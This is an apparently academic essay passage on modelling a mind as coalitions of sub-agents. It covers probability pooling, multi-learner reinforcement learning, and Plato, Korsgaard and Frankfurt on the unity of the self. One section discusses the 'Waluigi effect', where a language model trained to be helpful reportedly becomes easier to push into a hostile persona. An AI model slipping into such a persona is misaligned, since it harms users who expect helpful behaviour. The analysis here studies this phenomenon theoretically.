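Δ*ᵢ* = (*x* − *xᵢ*) log(*xᵢ* / (1 − *xᵢ*))

When two parts disagree, the pool's probability lies between theirs. If both give the first outcome a probability above 0.5, the pool is less confident than the more confident part, so that part loses. For example, parts with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 pool to about 0.79 with equal weights, so the first gains 0.08 and the second loses 0.25. If the parts favour opposite outcomes, both lose.

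Under linear pooling, unanimous gain is impossible however many outcomes there are. The proof uses the fact that entropy is strictly concave: when we mix distributions that aren't all the same, the mixture has more entropy than they have on average. Now take the weighted average of the parts' gaps:

Σ*wᵢ*Δ*ᵢ* = [Σ*wᵢH*(*Pᵢ*) − *H*(*P*)] − Σ*wᵢ*KL(*P* ‖ *Pᵢ*)

The bracket is negative by concavity. The last sum can't be negative, so subtracting it can't raise the total. The average gap is therefore below zero, which means at least one part loses.

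When there are three or more outcomes, logarithmic pooling can benefit every agent. Lee and colleagues prove this with a construction much like Nora's case. Every agent considers the same shared outcome almost certain, gives a small probability to a private favourite, and gives a far smaller probability to everyone else's favourites. Multiplying the probabilities nearly eliminates the private favourites, which leaves the shared outcome. This works for any weights, as long as no agent has all the weight.

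Some groups can't benefit from pooling, whatever the weights. The proof uses agents that are each nearly certain of a different outcome, and assumes that no weight falls below some fixed minimum. Suppose Nora's working, resting and careful parts each give their own first choice a probability of 0.98 and the other two options 0.01 each. With equal weights, the pool gives every option one third, and each part's expected score falls from −0.11 to −3.08. Other weights can help one part, but only by making another worse off. The theory is therefore least useful when the parts have strongly opposed aims and no compromise that they all like, which is when a person most needs a way to become one agent.

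### What counts as a gain

Even when every part gains from pooling, it is unclear what the gain means. A part's logarithmic score rises whenever its most likely outcome becomes certain, even without partners. Nora's working part could raise its score to −0.357 on its own by always choosing the extra hour, compared with −0.531 in the pool. It seems worse off alone only because Lee and colleagues assume that a lone agent acts at random, according to its probabilities, instead of choosing what it likes best.

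One of the paper's proofs merges an agent with a more extreme version of itself, which ranks the outcomes in the same order but with more confidence. The original agent gains from the merger unless it was indifferent between all the outcomes. It becomes more decisive without any exchange or compromise.

The result is different if each part's loss is risk as active inference defines it, which is the divergence between the pool and the part's own distribution. A part would then have no loss when alone and some loss in any pool that differed from its own distribution, so it could never gain by joining. Lee and colleagues prove that the logarithmic pool minimises the weighted average of these divergences, so it would still be the best compromise.

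The result also depends on how we describe the outcomes. Suppose we record only whether Nora does any work tonight, counting finishing and the extra hour as one outcome. The working part then gives work a probability of 0.999, and the resting part gives it 0.701. With only two outcomes, the parts can't both gain, and here the working part loses 0.13. A language model's list of tokens is a natural set of outcomes for a single step, but there is no such list for a person's options.

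Lee and colleagues also consider agents whose welfare is separate from their probabilities. In one example, three agents are each nearly certain of a different outcome, but each wants the outcome the next one expects. Pooling their probabilities gives each outcome a probability of one third, so all three expect to do better. They actually gain only if the pooled distribution also controls what happens; if it is only a forecast, they have just become more hopeful.

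### Parts within parts

Coalitional agency holds that sub-agents consist of further sub-agents, so a mathematical version of it should still work when we divide a part into smaller ones. Logarithmic pooling passes one test of this. If the distributions of several smaller parts pool to give the working part's distribution, we can replace the working part with those smaller parts and divide its weight among them in proportion to their weights in that pool. Nora's overall distribution stays the same.

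Welfare is less well behaved, since a part can gain from joining a whole while something inside it loses. The working part, for instance, could be an equal pool of two smaller parts:

| | Finish | Extra hour | Bed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zealous part | 0.299 | 0.701 | 0.00001 |
| Relaxed part | 0.272 | 0.637 | 0.091 |

The zealous part loses so much when Nora goes to bed, which still happens 2.4 per cent of the time, that its expected score falls from −0.610 to −0.638. The working part gains 0.087, as before. Lee and colleagues prove that one can break any group's unanimity by dividing a member into sufficiently extreme parts. Whether everyone in a coalition benefits can therefore depend on how finely we divide it, even when its behaviour stays the same.

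Cloning a part causes no such trouble. If identical copies share the original's weight, each copy has the same gap as the original. But slightly adjusting copies of an arbitrary agent can't make them all gain if they must still pool to that agent, because their gains and losses cancel out to a first approximation (apart from a special case that the proof sets aside). A unanimous coalition that pools to a given agent therefore normally needs parts that differ substantially from it. If such a coalition exists for one agent, any sufficiently similar agent can also be divided into parts that all gain.

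It is easy to find some way to divide an agent into parts. If an agent *P* gives every outcome some probability, almost any distribution *Q* can serve as one part, with the other part proportional to *P*²/*Q*. Pooling the two with equal weights gives back *P*, because the square root of (*P*²/*Q*) × *Q* is *P*. Lee and colleagues extend this to any number of distinct parts and show that one can fix some of them in advance. Nora's behaviour therefore fits a huge number of different sets of sub-agents, including ones in which a part devoted to gardening has half the weight. We can't tell from her choices alone which of these parts exist, if any do.

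### Helpful and hostile personas

Lee and colleagues apply their theory to the Waluigi effect, a reported phenomenon in which users sometimes find it easier to bring out the opposite character after a language model has been trained to be helpful. The effect is named after Luigi's spiteful counterpart in Nintendo's games. Lee and colleagues represent the model as a logarithmic pool of personas, including a benevolent one called Luigi.

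Suppose training gives Luigi more weight but must keep the model's overall behaviour close to what it was. If Luigi's extra weight would by itself change the behaviour more than this limit allows, the theorem implies that either a persona that opposes Luigi must gain weight or one that resembles it must lose weight.

The limit on change is realistic, because developers often penalise a model during fine-tuning for drifting too far from the original. But this limit also keeps the model's overall behaviour nearly unchanged, so Waluigi's extra weight doesn't make the model much more hostile. Training could also reduce the weight of a persona much like Luigi, in which case Waluigi's weight needn't increase at all. The theorem describes one way the effect could arise, but doesn't show that it does arise that way.

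In a second theorem, Lee and colleagues compare strengthening Luigi with first bringing out the hostile persona, Waluigi, and then suppressing it. For the same small amount of change, the second strategy can reduce the probability of harmful outputs further. Each persona provides a direction in which training can push the model, so bringing out Waluigi adds a direction. The largest possible reduction depends on how well the available directions line up with the harmful outputs.

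This argument is correct but incomplete, because the new direction doesn't have to be hostile. Any new direction correlated with harmful outputs, positively or negatively, would help for the same reason. The comparison also starts both strategies from the same model, so it leaves out any damage done by bringing out the hostile persona. Lee and colleagues present the analysis as a theoretical baseline that holds approximately for small changes. They use "persona", "Luigi" and "Waluigi" as convenient names for components of a probability model, and don't claim to have found them in a trained network.

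In *When Do Transformer Components Compose?*, Ren, Lee and Kondor apply the welfare gap to three real networks, Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. All three are fairly small transformers, the design behind most language models. They divide each network into components and measure gaps for single components, random groupings and groupings found by a genetic algorithm, which searches by repeatedly varying and selecting candidate solutions. A grouping passes if no group has a negative gap. The measurements were stable on data held back from the original calculation, but whether they carried over to a different collection of texts depended on the network and on how finely it was divided.

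Ren and colleagues deliberately test the gap separately from any claim about sub-agents, so even a reliable gap wouldn't show whether the components have aims. The plain-language summary of *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* calls the hidden parts of a model both "subagents" and "behavioral tendencies", but the two are different. A habit of ending stories sadly is a tendency that could be written as a distribution and pooled with others, but it has no beliefs and doesn't pursue anything.

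## Whether the parts have preferences to aggregate

Every rule for combining preferences takes for granted that the parts have some. A reader who commented on Demski's *In Defense of Goodness* questioned this. Demski had suggested that the brain may contain several independent systems that learn from different rewards, and that in the extreme case every region that learns might be a sub-agent with a reward signal of its own. The reader replied that parts like these can't vote, assign utilities or bargain, so a self made of them must arise in some other way. The reply has three premises:

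- Voting, assigning utilities and bargaining all require attitudes to possible worlds, including worlds that never come about.
- Simple reinforcement learners, which adjust their behaviour according to the rewards they receive, have no such attitudes.
- The parts of a self are simple reinforcement learners.

The first premise fits the rules described so far. To vote against the extra hour, Nora's resting part needs some view of a night when she works for an hour and then sleeps. To bargain, it also needs a view of what happens if the parts never agree. The reader adds that decision theorists usually take a space of possible worlds as given and ask only whether an agent's attitudes to those worlds are rational. Their methods don't apply to a system without such a space.

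### How a Q-learner learns

The reader's example of a simple reinforcement learner is a Q-learner, a design that Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989. As Humphrys (1995) explains in *W-learning*, a Q-learner keeps a number *Q*(*x*, *a*) for each action *a* that it could take in each state *x*. The number estimates the total reward that will follow if the learner takes that action and then acts as well as it can, with later rewards counting for less. When it takes the action, receives a reward *r* and arrives in a new state *y*, it updates the number:

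*Q*(*x*, *a*) ← (1 − α)*Q*(*x*, *a*) + α(*r* + γ max*ᵦ* *Q*(*y*, *b*))

The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the old estimate. The discount factor γ, which is less than one, shrinks a reward for each step of delay. The last term is the learner's current estimate for the best action *b* in the new state. If the learner keeps trying every action in every state, and α shrinks at a suitable rate, the estimates converge on the true values. The learner then does best by always taking the action with the highest estimate.

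Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching some food, and γ is 0.9. The robot learns a value of 1 for the last step towards the food, 0.9 for the step before it, and 0.81 for the one before that. Then someone removes the food. If α is 0.5, the value of the last step falls to 0.5 when the robot next takes it and finds nothing. The step before keeps its value of 0.9 until the robot takes that step again, when it falls to 0.675. A person who saw the food being removed would revise both values at once, but the robot can't, because it has no record of where the food was or which step leads to which.

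In *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (2022), simulated learners of this "model-free" kind stayed in the same area when a barrier blocked a route they had learned, and often failed if the new route first led away from the goal. "Model-based" learners, which plan with a map, usually chose better routes but had to explore a great deal after the maze changed. A third design, which stores predictions about which places follow which, at first made much the same mistakes as the model-free learners but then adapted faster. So a learner can have more or less of a world model, and it isn't obvious how much it would need before it had preferences to aggregate.

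Real Q-learners often use a neural network instead of a table, so they can assign values to situations they have never encountered. The reader doubts that this amounts to having an opinion about a possible world, because we would first have to turn the world into something the learner could observe, and the result might depend on how we did it. A picture of Nora's bedroom by daylight might get a different value from one of the same room by lamplight. We couldn't point out the inconsistency and ask the learner to think again. If we built in a way to do that, the reader says, the learner would no longer be a mere reinforcement learner.

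That last move makes the second premise harder to refute but less informative, because it excludes any learner that turns out to have beliefs. The reader admits that the claim may depend on how one uses the words. It is easier to judge whether anything important is missing by looking at systems in which such learners share control.

### Bidding for control of a robot

Humphrys put several Q-learners in one simulated robot, each with rewards of its own. In every state, each learner suggests an action and attaches a bid, *W*, and the robot carries out the action with the highest bid. The learners that lost then adjust their bids:

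*Wᵢ*(*x*) ← (1 − α)*Wᵢ*(*x*) + α[*Qᵢ*(*x*, *aᵢ*) − (*rᵢ* + γ max*ᵦ* *Qᵢ*(*y*, *b*))]

The square brackets contain the value the learner expected from its own action minus the value of what happened instead. A bid therefore estimates how much value the learner loses when the robot takes a different action. A learner that avoids predators bids almost nothing when none are near, because the robot's choice of action then makes no difference to it. The winner's bid stays fixed. If it were updated too, it would fall towards zero, because a learner loses nothing when the robot takes its action, and control would keep switching between learners.

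A shorter paper by Humphrys, also called *W-learning*, tests the idea in a grid world where a robot has to bring food to a nest, one piece at a time, among wandering predators. One learner gets a reward when the robot picks up food, another when it arrives at the nest, and a third when it escapes a predator. Humphrys tried five sizes for each reward, giving 125 robots. The best forager had rewards of 0.7 for food, 0.1 for the nest and 0.5 for escape. Per 100 steps, it brought home 7.2 pieces of food and met a predator 0.05 times.

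None of the three learners had the aim of getting food to the nest. In a related robot, whose rewards Humphrys found with a genetic algorithm, the food learner's bids fell below zero as soon as the robot was carrying food, which means the food learner did better when the robot ignored it. It couldn't sense the nest, so it couldn't learn how to unload and look for more food, and it depended on the nest learner to do this. Neither learner had any information that the other existed, although an observer might take this for a deal between them.

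The bids show how much each part stands to lose, which Arrow's framework leaves out. Humphrys says that a Q-learner may be unable to explain why it wants something, "but it certainly knows how much". The learners' scales are still hard to compare, though, because doubling one learner's rewards doubles its bids. Whoever sets the rewards therefore also decides how much each learner counts, and in these experiments Humphrys or his genetic algorithm set them.

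The robot's behaviour also doesn't look much like a weighted sum of the learners' preferences. With the nest reward at 0.1 and the escape reward at 0.7, the robot foraged 6.67 pieces of food per 100 steps when the food reward was 0.5, 0.37 when it was 0.7, and 0.06 when it was 0.9. If the robot had been maximising a weighted sum, giving food more weight should not have made it forage less. Chance may explain some of the drop, but W-learning differs from a weighted sum in two ways.

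Which part wins can depend on history. Suppose Nora's working and resting parts would each lose 10 if the careful part were in charge, and 2 if the other were. The careful part would lose 3 under either of them. The careful part can't stay in charge, because the other two will soon outbid it. But whichever of those two is ahead once their bids have passed 3 will keep control for good, since the other's bid then falls to 2. So two people with the same parts as Nora could end up with different parts in control. As with Critch's shifting weights, this happens without any change in the parts' goals.

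The other is that W-learning can only choose an action that one of the parts suggests, so it can miss a good compromise. Nora's working part would suggest finishing and her resting part would suggest going to bed. Neither would suggest the extra hour, even if both liked it almost as much as their favourite.

### Buying and selling the next step

A market can coordinate parts even simpler than these. Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020), in *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, describe a society of bidders, each of which can make only one kind of change to the world. At every step they bid for the right to act. The highest bidder pays the second-highest bid and makes its change. It then collects any reward from the environment, plus the winning bid in the next auction, as if it were selling its work to whoever acts next.

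Suppose Nora's chapter could be produced by three such bidders. A drafter turns the original into a draft, and a reviser turns a draft into a chapter that earns 10. A third bidder turns the original straight into a poor chapter that earns 6. Ignoring discounting, the reviser will bid up to 10 for a draft. The drafter can sell a draft for 10, so it will bid up to 10 for the original and beat the third bidder. The society takes the better route even though the drafter only has to learn what drafts sell for and needs no view about finished chapters.

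Chang and colleagues prove that this works in general, in the sense that the right bids form a Nash equilibrium, where no bidder can gain by changing only its own bid. In this equilibrium, each bidder bids the total reward the society would get if that bidder acted now and the society acted optimally afterwards. The highest bid then always belongs to the best action. But a winner who pays only the second-highest bid can raise its own bid without paying more, which inflates earlier bidders' estimates of what their work is worth. To prevent this, Chang and colleagues give every bidder an identical copy, whose matching bid sets the price.

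The idea is much older than their proof. In the "bucket brigade" that John Holland described in 1985, winners paid their bids directly to the winners of the previous step. Eric Baum worked out in the 1990s how much they should bid. Chang and colleagues were the first, as far as they knew, to prove that an equilibrium among the bidders matches the best policy for the whole. The proof doesn't guarantee that learners will find that equilibrium, but in their simulations the version with twins and matching payments performed best.

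This makes one competent agent out of many simple ones, but it doesn't aggregate the bidders' preferences, because they have none about the task until the market gives them some. The society's aim, set by the reward for the finished chapter, is there from the start, and the bids follow from it as prices carry the reward back to the drafter. With twins, the winner at equilibrium pays exactly what its work is worth, so it makes no profit and has no stake in the society's success.

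The robot comes closer to the order that aggregation needs, because its learners have different rewards before they compete and its behaviour depends on all of them. But it is hard to find a ranking of the robot's options in any one learner. The food learner distinguishes only 20 states, while the whole robot distinguishes 1,800. The food learner can't distinguish two situations that differ only in whether a predator is approaching. This is different from being indifferent between them, which would involve comparing them and finding them equally good.

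### Why summed action values can go wrong

If the learners' action values were added up, instead of the highest bidder winning, Nora's extra hour could be chosen. But the obvious way of adding them can leave the whole agent unable to act. *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the problem with a character in a maze, with a piece of fruit one step away in each of three directions. Each of three learners is rewarded for reaching a different piece. Moving towards one piece takes the character a step further from the other two.

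Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and each piece gives a reward of 1. If the character moves to the first piece, the learner rewarded for that piece gets 1 immediately. The estimate for each of the other two is 0.9², or 0.81, which assumes that learner will turn the character round and reach its own piece two steps later. If the character stays put, the estimate for each of the three learners is 0.9, which assumes that learner will reach its own piece on the next move.

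Moving: 1 + 0.81 + 0.81 = 2.62

Staying: 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.70

So the character stays where it is, and because the same calculation applies at every later step, it never moves. Each learner calculates value as if it will control the character from the next step onwards, which can't be true of all of them. The 2.70 for staying is unattainable because the character would have to be in three places at once. The best it can do is collect the pieces one after another, for a total value of 1 + 0.81 + 0.656, or about 2.47.

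The general fault is that the sum takes each learner's best next action separately, when the whole can take only one action. Adding up the separate maxima always gives at least as much as the maximum of the sum, and it gives more when the learners disagree:

Σ*ᵢ* max*ₐ* *Qᵢ*(*x*, *a*) ≥ max*ₐ* Σ*ᵢ* *Qᵢ*(*x*, *a*)

Nora could get stuck in the same way with only two options. Suppose finishing is worth 1 to her working part, going to bed is worth 1 to her resting part, and either choice ends the matter. If she sits at her desk for another minute and does neither, each part expects to get its way next, so the minute scores 1.8, while finishing and going to bed each score 1. Laroche and colleagues distinguish this from Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves because it can't choose between food and drink that attract it equally. A coin toss would save the donkey by breaking the tie, but it wouldn't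 help Nora's parts, because doing nothing scores strictly higher than either option.

One remedy is to make the learners discount future rewards more heavily. In the example with three pieces of fruit, a discount factor of 0.5 or less removes the trap, but the learners then give very little weight to anything more than a few steps away. Another remedy is to have each learner assume that future actions will be random. This also removes the trap, but it makes the learners too cautious. When the character is close to a dangerous ghost, they expect a collision because a random walk would probably lead to one, so the character leaves nearby fruit uneaten.

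Laroche and colleagues' preferred remedy has each learner predict what the whole will actually do and value actions on that basis. In the fruit example, the learners then expect to get their pieces in turn. Moving is worth about 2.47, while staying for one step first is worth 0.9 × 2.47, or 2.22, so the character moves. In 2003, Stuart Russell and Andrew Zimdars had compared learners that assume their own best action will come next with learners that use the action the whole takes. Laroche and colleagues show that predicting the whole's actions leads to the best overall policy if every learner can observe the full state. They have no such guarantee when each learner sees only part of it, though the method still did well in their tests.

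For Nora, the remedy amounts to each part giving up the assumption that it is the whole person. This also changes what there is to aggregate, because a part's action values now depend on what the whole will do, which in turn depends on the parts' action values. The values therefore aren't the fixed inputs that an aggregation rule requires. The rewards are fixed, and Laroche and colleagues define the reward for the whole as a weighted sum of the parts' rewards. But the designers specify that sum, and the parts neither set the weights nor agree to them. Evolution may have produced a similar sum for Nora, as a defender of aggregation could argue, but it would have combined her parts' rewards, not their opinions about how she should live.

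### One learner or many

Despite this trouble, people build agents out of parts without preferences, usually because the parts learn faster. In the maze game that Laroche and colleagues used, there are 75 places where fruit may appear and two moving ghosts, which makes about 10²⁸ possible states. A learner responsible for one piece of fruit can ignore nearly all of this detail. Laroche and colleagues report that an earlier version of this design learned much faster than undivided learners in the same game and reached a better solution. A related system used hundreds of learners to master the arcade game Ms. Pac-Man.

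In *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* (2023), Zack Dulberg and colleagues compared the two designs on a problem closer to Nora's. Their simulated agents had to keep several bodily variables near target levels. One design had a single learner with one overall measure of success, and the other had a separate learner for each need. The divided agents coped better with changes in the environment and with a growing number of needs, and they explored without special instructions to do so. This supports the idea that a mind might benefit from having parts with separate aims. It doesn't show that the parts vote, and in all these systems the designers chose how to combine the parts.

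These were small learners in simple worlds, and later results cast some doubt on whether a successful learner can stay that simple. In *Emergence of Belief-Like Representations through Reinforcement Learning*, Hennig, Pinto and colleagues (2023) studied tasks in which animals must predict rewards without seeing everything relevant. A standard view is that animals first form beliefs about the hidden facts and then use those beliefs to estimate value. Hennig and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one moment to the next, to predict reward directly, and it still developed something like beliefs.

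A theorem from 2025 goes further, showing that any agent that performs well enough on a sufficiently varied set of simple goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that one can extract the model from the agent's behaviour. The better the agent performs, or the more complex its goals, the more accurate the model must be. The proof assumes the agent can observe its environment completely, and researchers are looking for similar results for agents that can't.

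The theorem doesn't apply to a learner with only one fixed goal, such as the food learner in Humphrys's robot. It suggests that Nora as a whole must have a model of the world, but her resting part may or may not have one. This supports the argument against aggregation by giving a reason why the whole might have attitudes to possible worlds when the parts don't. But the argument also needs the parts to be narrow, and some of Demski's candidates may not be. He suggests, for example, that the basal ganglia learn without a model while the cortex and hippocampus learn with one, and a part that can plan with a model of the world has at least some of what it needs to vote.

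The argument therefore refutes the idea that simple learners make decisions by voting. It doesn't rule out aggregation among more capable parts, or aggregation by someone else. For example, a person with two dogs can weigh up what each would like, even though the dogs don't vote.

### The regress of inner agents

Making the parts more capable creates a different problem. If Nora's parts have beliefs, make plans and negotiate, then each of them is an agent whose unity and values need explaining as much as hers do. Minsky wanted to avoid this puzzle about homunculi. It has come up again with shard theory, which says that rewards gradually build an agent's values out of "shards" that each influence decisions in particular situations. In some versions, the shards eventually become rational agents that negotiate with one another. A critic objects that the mystery was always how crude heuristics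 turn into a rational agent, and that this leaves the same thing to be explained about each shard.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett answered the regress in *Brainstorms* (1978) by arguing that inner agents are harmless as long as each is less capable than the agent it helps to explain. We can explain a clever person by a team of narrower specialists, and each specialist by a team of less intelligent ones. Eventually we reach parts that only have to answer yes or no, which a machine can do.

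Dennett's reply works as a defence of inner agents, but it limits what aggregation can explain. If the parts get simpler at each level, at some point they become too simple to have preferences about the options the whole faces. Below that point, something other than a vote or a bargain must hold them together, and the robot and the market of bidders show that other arrangements can. Above it, aggregation may still be a good explanation, just as we can explain a country's laws by how its members of parliament voted without finding a parliament inside each member. But coalitional agency can't explain sub-agents this way at every level.

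Some people doubt that a human mind has an upper level of this kind. One critic says that the idea of a mind as several agents is much more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists. In the critic's view, a brain has components with different abilities and tendencies, and calling them agents adds very little. The critic expects the same to be true of advanced AI systems built around language models. The remark about neuroscientists is only an impression. Neuroscientists do commonly distinguish several learning systems in the brain, but a learning system isn't necessarily an agent, so their work doesn't refute the critic.

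A reasonable test is whether a part could run the body by itself. Humphrys's learners pass, because he designed them so that any one could control the robot if the others were gone. Even so, he concedes in a footnote that on a stricter definition the robot might be the only agent, with varying software inside it. Nora's resting part would have more trouble passing. To get her to bed, it would have to know where the bedroom is, remember to set an alarm and perhaps write to her editor. It could do this only by using the knowledge and skills that her working part uses to translate, and then it is hard to say how it differs from Nora when she is tired.

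## Philosophical accounts of how a self is made one

If it is hard to tell Nora's resting part from a tired Nora, we need another reason to think she has parts. Plato gives one in *The Republic*. He also asks what the parts must do to act as one, and his answer doesn't rely on voting or bargaining.

### The thirsty man

Plato's argument has three premises:

- Nothing can do opposite things to the same object at the same time with the same part of itself.
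- Wanting a drink and refusing it are opposites.
- Thirsty people sometimes refuse a drink while they are still thirsty.

It follows that one part of such a person wants the drink and another part refuses it. Archers don't break the rule about opposites when they push and pull a bow at the same time, because they push with one hand and pull with the other. Plato calls the first part appetite. He assigns the refusal to reason, because it comes from working out that the drink would do harm. He adds a third part, spirit, which is the source of anger and pride. In one of his stories, Leontius longs to look at some corpses, is disgusted with himself, and curses his own eyes. His anger can't belong to appetite, because it is directed at appetite.

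The argument seems to produce too many parts. Suppose the smell of a cake attracts Nora and the look of it repels her. Both reactions are appetites, so appetite itself must have two parts, and mixed feelings within either part would divide that part again. Plato uses the same reasoning elsewhere about a grieving man who wants both to give in to his sorrow and to resist it.

One way to limit this problem is to require that the two attitudes be opposed and concern the same object. Most inner conflicts don't meet this condition. Nora's working part wants a finished chapter and her resting part wants sleep, and neither objects to what the other wants. They only compete for the same four hours. So Plato's premises don't show that Nora has these two parts, although they still show that she has two parts in the case of the cake.

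The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives a better reply in *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (1999). She points out that Plato finds two parts even in a thirsty man who drinks. The man's appetite asks for the drink, and something else in him assents. On this reading, Plato distinguishes the parts by their jobs. Appetite makes a proposal, reason decides whether to act on it, and spirit carries out the decision despite pain or distraction. However many appetites Nora has, they all do the same job, so there are still only three parts. But although Nora has to decide on proposals, the argument doesn't show that a sub-agent, a part of her with its own goals, does this for her.

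### The city and the soul

Plato compares these parts to three classes in a city. Rulers make the laws, soldiers enforce the laws and defend the city, and farmers, craftsmen and traders supply what the city needs. The city is wise if its rulers are wise and brave if its soldiers are brave. It is moderate if all three classes agree about who should rule, and it is just if each class does only its own work.

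Korsgaard explains why this counts as justice by describing how a city acts. The people ask for a road, the rulers say yes or no, and officials carry out the decision. A constitution sets out who does each of these things and how. If a president who needs the consent of congress to go to war does so without it, the president has taken over congress's role, which is a familiar kind of injustice. When everyone does this, the city falls into civil war and can no longer act, though its factions still can.

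Plato thinks that even a gang of robbers has to treat its own members fairly to rob anyone, and that a person whose parts treat one another unjustly can't achieve anything either.

### Combat and constitution

Korsgaard contrasts this picture with what she calls the combat model, in which reason and passion are two forces and the stronger one wins. Humphrys's simulated robot, whose learners outbid one another for control, works roughly like this. Korsgaard objects that the model leaves out the person. If Nora goes to bed only because one force in her overpowered another, it is unclear how going to bed differs from blushing or twitching. We could add a Nora who chooses between reason and passion, but then we need to know how she chooses. If she weighs their merits, she already sides with reason, and it is hard to see how she could ever choose passion.

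On the constitution model, an action belongs to the whole person if it comes about in the way her constitution specifies. If a Spartan attacks an Athenian, Sparta has not gone to war unless the attacker was a soldier acting on its rulers' orders. Similarly, going to bed is Nora's act if she considered her tiredness and decided to give in to it. She follows reason because, under her constitution, decisions are made by reason, not because she is identical to her reason, since her appetites are just as much hers.

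Korsgaard had already argued in 1989 that people need unity of this kind. *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* replies to Derek Parfit, who held that no deep fact makes someone the same person over time. Korsgaard grants this for the sake of argument, but gives two practical reasons why each of us must be one agent.

The simpler reason is that each of us has only one body. If the two halves of Nora's brain sent contradictory orders to her limbs, neither would get anything done, so they have to settle on one course of action. The other reason is that deliberating requires a single point of view. Nora can't decide what to do by waiting to see which of her desires is strongest, even though an observer may think that the strongest always wins. She has to look for reasons to act on one desire or another, and treat the choice as hers.

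The argument also applies over time, because most of what people care about takes time. Nora can't translate a book in an evening, so if she works tonight for the sake of the book, she is already acting as someone who will still be working on it in the spring. Korsgaard writes, "You are one continuing person because you have one life to lead."

Having one body gives Korsgaard's argument less support than it needs. A body can do several things at once, as when Nora makes tea while worrying about a sentence. When its parts must move together, simple bidding can be enough to coordinate them. Humphrys's robot coordinates its one body well, yet it has no point of view from which it considers its learners' suggestions. The argument therefore depends mostly on the need to deliberate, and it applies only to creatures that deliberate. Korsgaard could accept this. She says that we must see ourselves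 as choosing when we decide what to do, and that this is compatible with a causal explanation of the same behaviour.

Her argument also helps answer whether Nora's values would still be hers if they changed. Korsgaard thinks people can survive drastic changes of character as long as they bring about the changes themselves. If a coward sincerely wants to be brave and takes a drug that makes him brave, he remains the same person, but he might not if a surgeon made him brave without asking. This separates growing up from brainwashing, at least in clear cases. Korsgaard leaves open whether someone changed by a tragedy is still the same person.

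### Acting as self-constitution

By 1999 Korsgaard was making a stronger claim, that we make ourselves into unified agents by acting. To see herself as the cause of what she does, Nora must identify with the principle on which she chooses. Otherwise the principle is just one more force in her, and she is a spectator. The principle must also apply beyond the present case. If her reason for going to bed tonight would not apply on any other night, however similar, then nothing distinguishes her from the impulse she is acting on. Over a week, she would be only a series of impulses. So to act at all, she must treat her reason as a rule for every relevantly similar case.

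A person can revise her rule later. Korsgaard's example is someone who becomes a doctor because he wants to be one. That can't be his whole reason, since it would fail if everyone wanted to be a doctor, so the full reason must mention that people need doctors. A person who notices this improves the rule instead of giving up on having one.

This requirement is easy to meet because, as Korsgaard accepts, "I'll do whatever I feel like" is also a principle. The argument therefore shows that Nora must have some principle, but doesn't settle which one. It explains how her acts can be hers, but most of her values must come from somewhere else. Like Kant, Korsgaard thinks one can derive ordinary morality from the form of a principle, but she doesn't attempt that here.

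Requiring an action to come from a just constitution also risks implying that bad people never act, and so can't be blamed for anything. Korsgaard answers that a house is meant to provide shelter, so one with a leaking roof is a bad house, but it is still a house. Similarly, every action is an attempt to unify the person, and a bad action is a failed attempt. For example, Harriet is free to run her own life, but whenever she has an important decision to make, she asks her friend Emma and does what Emma says. Harriet still governs herself, but badly, because she lets Emma decide for her.

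Pauer-Studer (2017), in *Korsgaard's Constitutivism and the Possibility of Bad Action*, proposes a different solution, based on a distinction between two kinds of rules. Some rules make an activity possible, as the rules of chess do, while others regulate an activity that could exist without them, as speed limits do for driving. Pauer-Studer applies this distinction to Kant's moral law, aiming to show that someone can break the moral law and still be an autonomous agent.

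### What a constitution adds to a voting rule

An aggregation rule only maps the parts' preferences to a result. Suppose Nora's parts have the same rankings on Monday and Tuesday, and she finishes a chapter both nights. On Monday she thinks it over and decides to finish. On Tuesday she decides to go to bed but can't make herself leave the desk. The inputs and the result are the same, so no aggregation rule can distinguish the two nights. On the constitution model, finishing the chapter is fully Nora's act only on Monday. Counting her reason as an extra voter wouldn't help, because the rule would then record that reason lost on Tuesday, but not that reason had the authority to decide.

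A constitution also gives the losers grounds to accept the result. An acquittal stands even if new evidence of guilt turns up, and the winner of an election takes office even if a better candidate lost. Korsgaard argues that we accept such results because we can't act together without some procedure. That the procedures usually get things right can't be the only reason, since it would give us no reason to follow one when we know it has gone wrong. Outvoted citizens can then regard a decision they opposed as their own city's decision.

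Finally, a vote can't settle whether to vote. In Korsgaard's book *Self-Constitution* (2009), a hundred people want to form a state. Ninety-eight want majority rule and two want a man named Solomon to rule. The ninety-eight can't appeal to their numbers, because the dispute is about whether numbers should decide. Korsgaard takes from Kant the idea that once people govern themselves as a republic, through offices and laws, it no longer matters that they had no legitimate way to choose their first ruler. So a voting rule can be part of a constitution but can't create one. The committees that List and Pettit describe face the same limit, because their members must already treat the outcome of a vote as the group's view.

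It is much less clear what acceptance could mean inside one person. A citizen can dislike a law and still see why it binds her, but thirst can't understand reasons. If thirst accepts a refusal just by fading, then a pill that stopped Nora feeling thirsty would count as persuading it. If acceptance takes more than this, appetite has to understand procedures, and the parts are again as complicated as people. Korsgaard's best option is to say that Nora does the accepting. But then her parts are unified by how she treats them, so she must already exist. Korsgaard replies that Nora becomes a unified agent by deliberating and isn't there beforehand. That may be right, but it doesn't describe how a brain without a unified agent could start to deliberate.

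### Frankfurt's addicts

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt tried to explain what makes a desire someone's own without giving parts of the self different jobs. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), he described two drug addicts with equally strong cravings. The unwilling addict wants his craving not to move him to act, so when he takes the drug, he feels that something other than himself made him do it. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to bring it back if it faded. Frankfurt says that each identifies with one of his desires, and the unwilling addict identifies with the one that loses. He uses the term "wanton" for a creature that has no preference about which of its desires prevails.

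This account fits Nora's Tuesday. She wanted her desire to sleep to be the one that moved her, and it wasn't. But her desire about her desires is one more desire, and we can ask what makes it more truly hers than the others. If the answer is that she wants to have it, we can ask the same about that further desire, and so on without end. Gary Watson raised this objection in 1975, arguing that a person could be a wanton about higher desires as easily as about lower ones.

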